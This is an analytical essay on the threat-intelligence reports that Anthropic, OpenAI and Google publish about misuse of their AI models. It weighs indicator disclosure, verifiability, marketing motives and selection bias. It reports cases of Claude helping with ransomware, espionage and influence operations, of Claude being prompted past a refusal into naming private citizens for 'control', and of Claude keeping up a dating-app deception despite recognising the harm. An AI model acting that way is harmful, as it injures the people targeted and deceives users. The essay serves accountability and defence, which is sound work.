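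Hughes and colleagues are rightly suspicious of companies' case studies, because companies have reasons to present small experiments as major trends. But their own source could lead them to understate AI's effect, since they studied forums that anyone can join, which provide little evidence about closed groups. They argue that if AI had transformed hacking, forum members would be selling the tools and guides to one another. That is a good argument about ordinary forum users, but a ransomware gang with a working method would have every reason to keep it secret.

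## What the reports disclose and whether outsiders can check it

Hughes, Collier and Thomas distrust companies' case studies, and readers often can't check one against other evidence. How much this matters depends on what readers want from the case study. A statement that somebody sold ransomware for $400 informs the public about a harm. A fingerprint of the ransomware file would let a hospital search its computers for it, and a copy would let another laboratory test whether the ransomware works as described. Anthropic's March and August 2025 reports informed the public well, but they gave defenders only a little to act on and outsiders even less with which to verify the claims.

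### What readers got in 2025

The March report explained its four cases plainly but gave defenders few details they could use. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), a blog post that the AI Incident Database republished, the security researcher Thomas Roccia called the report "super interesting" but listed what it lacked. The report included none of the technical indicators, often called indicators of compromise, that defenders search for. It also left out the names of the fake social media accounts, the industries that the recruitment fraudsters targeted, and any code from the novice's malware. Outsiders could follow up on little besides the screenshots of the influence operation's content.

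Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) is slightly too harsh in saying that Anthropic again published no technical indicators, such as IP addresses or prompts, in August. Anthropic printed the ransomware seller's dark web address and contact email, named three forums where the seller advertised, and gave the Telegram handle of the romance-scam bot. It also reported that the ransomware encrypts the first 256 kilobytes of a file, adds a new extension to its name and deletes the copies that Windows keeps for recovery. Security teams can look for that behaviour, although plenty of other ransomware does much the same.

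The report gives no file fingerprints. One would have been especially useful for the Russian-speaking developer's malware, because samples were already on VirusTotal, where analysts could have used the fingerprint to find and study them.

Outsiders can check parts of some August cases. The ransomware seller's adverts, the first dated 17 January 2025, appeared on forums that other researchers could search. Finding them would confirm that somebody sold ransomware, though not that Claude wrote it.

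The extortion case that opens the report is much harder to check. Anthropic doesn't name any victims or give a Bitcoin address that others could check for payments. It labels the instruction file, the attack summaries and the ransom notes as simulated, which presumably means it rewrote the originals. A simulated note illustrates Anthropic's claim but isn't evidence for it. Still, there are good reasons not to publish the originals, because a real ransom note would expose the victim and the real instructions might help other extortionists.

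The synthetic-identity case gives readers nothing to check, apparently because of an editing mistake. The report's whole account of the service is one sentence, which states that an actor launched it with Claude's help. The tactics, impact and actor profile below that sentence repeat the stolen-card case word for word, including its three services for testing whether cards still work. The stealer-log case also contains a sentence about refining "evasion techniques" that also appears in the account of the Russian-speaking malware developer, where it makes more sense. These mistakes don't show that Anthropic invented anything.

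### Private indicators and public prompts

Anthropic answers the complaint about indicators by saying that it shares them privately. It gave technical indicators from the extortion case to "key partners" and passed intelligence about the Chinese actor's Vietnamese campaign to the authorities. Publishing indicators would tell attackers which addresses to abandon, and some indicators could reveal who the victims were. But the key partners probably don't include small hospitals, and outsiders can't tell what Anthropic shared, how quickly, or whether it helped anyone find an intruder.

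Roccia also wanted Anthropic to publish the criminals' prompts, arguing that prompts are a new kind of indicator. NOVA, Roccia's open-source tool, searches prompts for suspicious patterns by matching keywords, comparing meanings and using a language model to evaluate them. Anthropic had not published any of the prompts, so Roccia guessed at them with the help of AI models and wrote rules to detect the guessed prompts. Those for the influence operation include a question about whether "my bot account" should like, comment on or ignore a post.

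Such rules could help AI companies and businesses that run their own chatbots, because they can see what people type. They wouldn't help the hospital, since an attacker's prompts to Claude don't normally pass through the victim's network. False alarms are also likely. One of Roccia's guesses for the recruitment fraud is a request to make a job posting sound professional and native, which honest recruiters presumably ask for every day. Publishing real prompts would also give other criminals something to copy.

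### The November 2025 espionage report

Critics repeated the complaint about indicators much more strongly in November 2025, when Anthropic announced what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, without substantial human intervention. That report is unsigned, so criticism of it is not criticism of the work published under Lebedev's name.

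The Stack, a technology news site, collected reactions to the report. One security consultant judged it "90% Flex 10% Value" because it gave defenders no indicators. Another specialist, who goes by djnn, objected that outsiders could verify very little of it. A report of this kind would normally include domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and the dates of their phishing emails. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would wipe out open-source models. Meta released open models, so LeCun had an interest in the argument too.

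Anthropic first wrote in its announcement that the attackers' system had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction greatly reduced the claimed speed of the attack but did not change the main claim.

The critics showed that outsiders couldn't confirm the report, not that it was wrong. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published a report with almost the opposite weakness. It described the attackers' methods and gave indicators, but Volexity had to infer that they were using a language model from signs such as their nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could settle the matter. To check a claim that AI carried out an operation, readers would need both the kind of evidence Anthropic had, of the model being used, and the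 kind Volexity had, of the attack itself, for that same operation.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, looks back on two years of reports on misuse, so OpenAI started about a year before Anthropic did. OpenAI has recently been naming the organisations that propagandists use as fronts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, identifies the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. Other researchers can compare the papers on the site with the originals.

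OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, released on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators appear to have controlled a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the organisation hired people in Latin America who apparently did original research in good faith. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category Five of its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level.

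People who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their successes, so their claims need checking against what news outlets published. Journalists can check some of these claims because they know the front organisation's name. Anthropic's March 2025 report identified neither the influence operator nor any of its accounts, so outside researchers had no comparable starting point.

Google also has the advantage of owning Mandiant, which organisations call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Mandiant's work, Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. That could let Google connect what attackers asked a model with what they did on a victim's network. Another edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools.

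Neither California nor the European Union appears to require public case studies like these. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, commits developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to regulators. A few of the crimes in Anthropic's reports might count as serious incidents, but Anthropic would have to report them only to the authorities.

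### Disclosure as marketing

Companies largely choose to publish these reports, so they may benefit from doing so. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, argued that the reports promote Anthropic. In Jones's view, if Chinese state hackers use Claude when they could use DeepSeek, that advertises Anthropic's lead, and the company also appears as the responsible member of a dangerous industry. Jones still credited Anthropic with publishing details that other companies often try to conceal. But the article also mentions research suggesting that scandals can put customers off and that vague or repetitive disclosures may make them suspicious.

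A report that serves as marketing can still be true, but the commercial motive matters most when a claim flatters the company or damages a rival and outsiders can't check it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of covertly extracting Claude's capabilities to train Alibaba's models, through more than 151 million exchanges in about three months. It makes similar accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese competitors. The accusations may well be right, but much of the evidence is in Anthropic's own account records.

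Admissions that embarrass Anthropic deserve more trust, because a company interested only in its image would probably have left them out. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In another, a Chinese studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Claude's reasoning sometimes identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness, but it continued the deception.

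### How selection distorts the picture

The cases in a report can together give a misleading impression of misuse, even if each one is accurate. A case appears only if someone misused Claude and Anthropic noticed, investigated and decided to publish it.

Anthropic sees only what happens on its own platform, and even less when a customer's contract rules out retaining data. In a biology case from the September report, a platform for virologists used a service with such a contract to hide what its users asked, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI also notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. An investigator at one company may therefore mistake part of an operation for the whole.

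Careless actors are also easier to catch and identify. The Iranian propagandists in the September report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters exposed the address of a server used to stage attacks. More careful people may have avoided detection, so the published cases may make threat actors look clumsier than they are. The same bias could affect the finding that most influence operations reach few real people, since an operation that hides well may also have more time to build an audience.

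Selecting cases for publication also favors striking ones. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) quotes the March report's statement that its cases were "representative of broader patterns" in Anthropic's monitoring. In August, Anthropic went further, writing that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models". Neither report gave the counts needed to support such a statement, and Claude's users are weak evidence about the users of other companies' models. Anthropic's later study of 832 banned accounts also includes only people the company caught.

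None of these reports estimates how much misuse Anthropic misses, but tips from outside give a hint. Two of the nine influence investigations in September 2026 began with such tips. OpenAI pointed Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and the research project All Eyes on Wagner, with its partner INPACT, led it to the one in the Central African Republic. Tips like these could support a rough estimate. If journalists independently found ten operations that used Claude, and Anthropic's systems had already caught six, Anthropic would be detecting about 60% of operations, at least among those that journalists can find.

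### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic released its next large report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The earlier reports focused on cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda. This one covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the unauthorised copying of Claude's abilities into other models. Anthropic also dropped the claim that its examples were representative, writing that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel activity.

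The report gives defenders much more to work with, including attackers' IP addresses for several intrusions. For the dating apps, it lists web domains, a server address and the brand names the studio sold them under. Anthropic shared details specific to the app stores privately with Apple and Google. For the French company's fake news network, Anthropic published a sample of the sites and offered the full list separately. Some indicators are fairly close to Roccia's idea of sharing prompts, including a Chinese surveillance team's characteristic vocabulary and document templates, and the output format that a Bangladeshi propagandist's program requested from Claude.

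The disclosure is still uneven. The report gives no technical indicators for the weapons cases or for the group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two undergraduates. One of its cases also suggests that indicators are losing some of their value. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. A published fingerprint of the malware might therefore not match later versions, although a victim could still use it to discover an old break-in.

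Several cases now have support from outside Anthropic. INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the Central African operation. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance product closely resembling one that Anthropic found under construction. Microsoft had already published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi technique that the Russian espionage group used. Anthropic also found that a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa exactly matched text Claude had generated. Anyone can look up the post, but confirming that Claude produced the text requires Anthropic's records.

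The biology cases are the hardest to verify and imply one of the most serious accusations. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries involved because the people were working scientists and it did not claim that they intended harm. Klein told The New York Times, according to The Next Web, that the company did not know whether one project, on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, was meant to produce a weapon. Naming a laboratory on that evidence could have endangered innocent people, but nobody else can examine the suspicion without the name.

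That chapter also contains the report's closest figure to a base rate. In a 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It published no similar count for hacking or propaganda, and it still didn't estimate how much it had missed. It also continued to choose the cases itself and keep the underlying conversations private. An independent auditor could inspect those conversations without making them public, but the report mentions no such audit.
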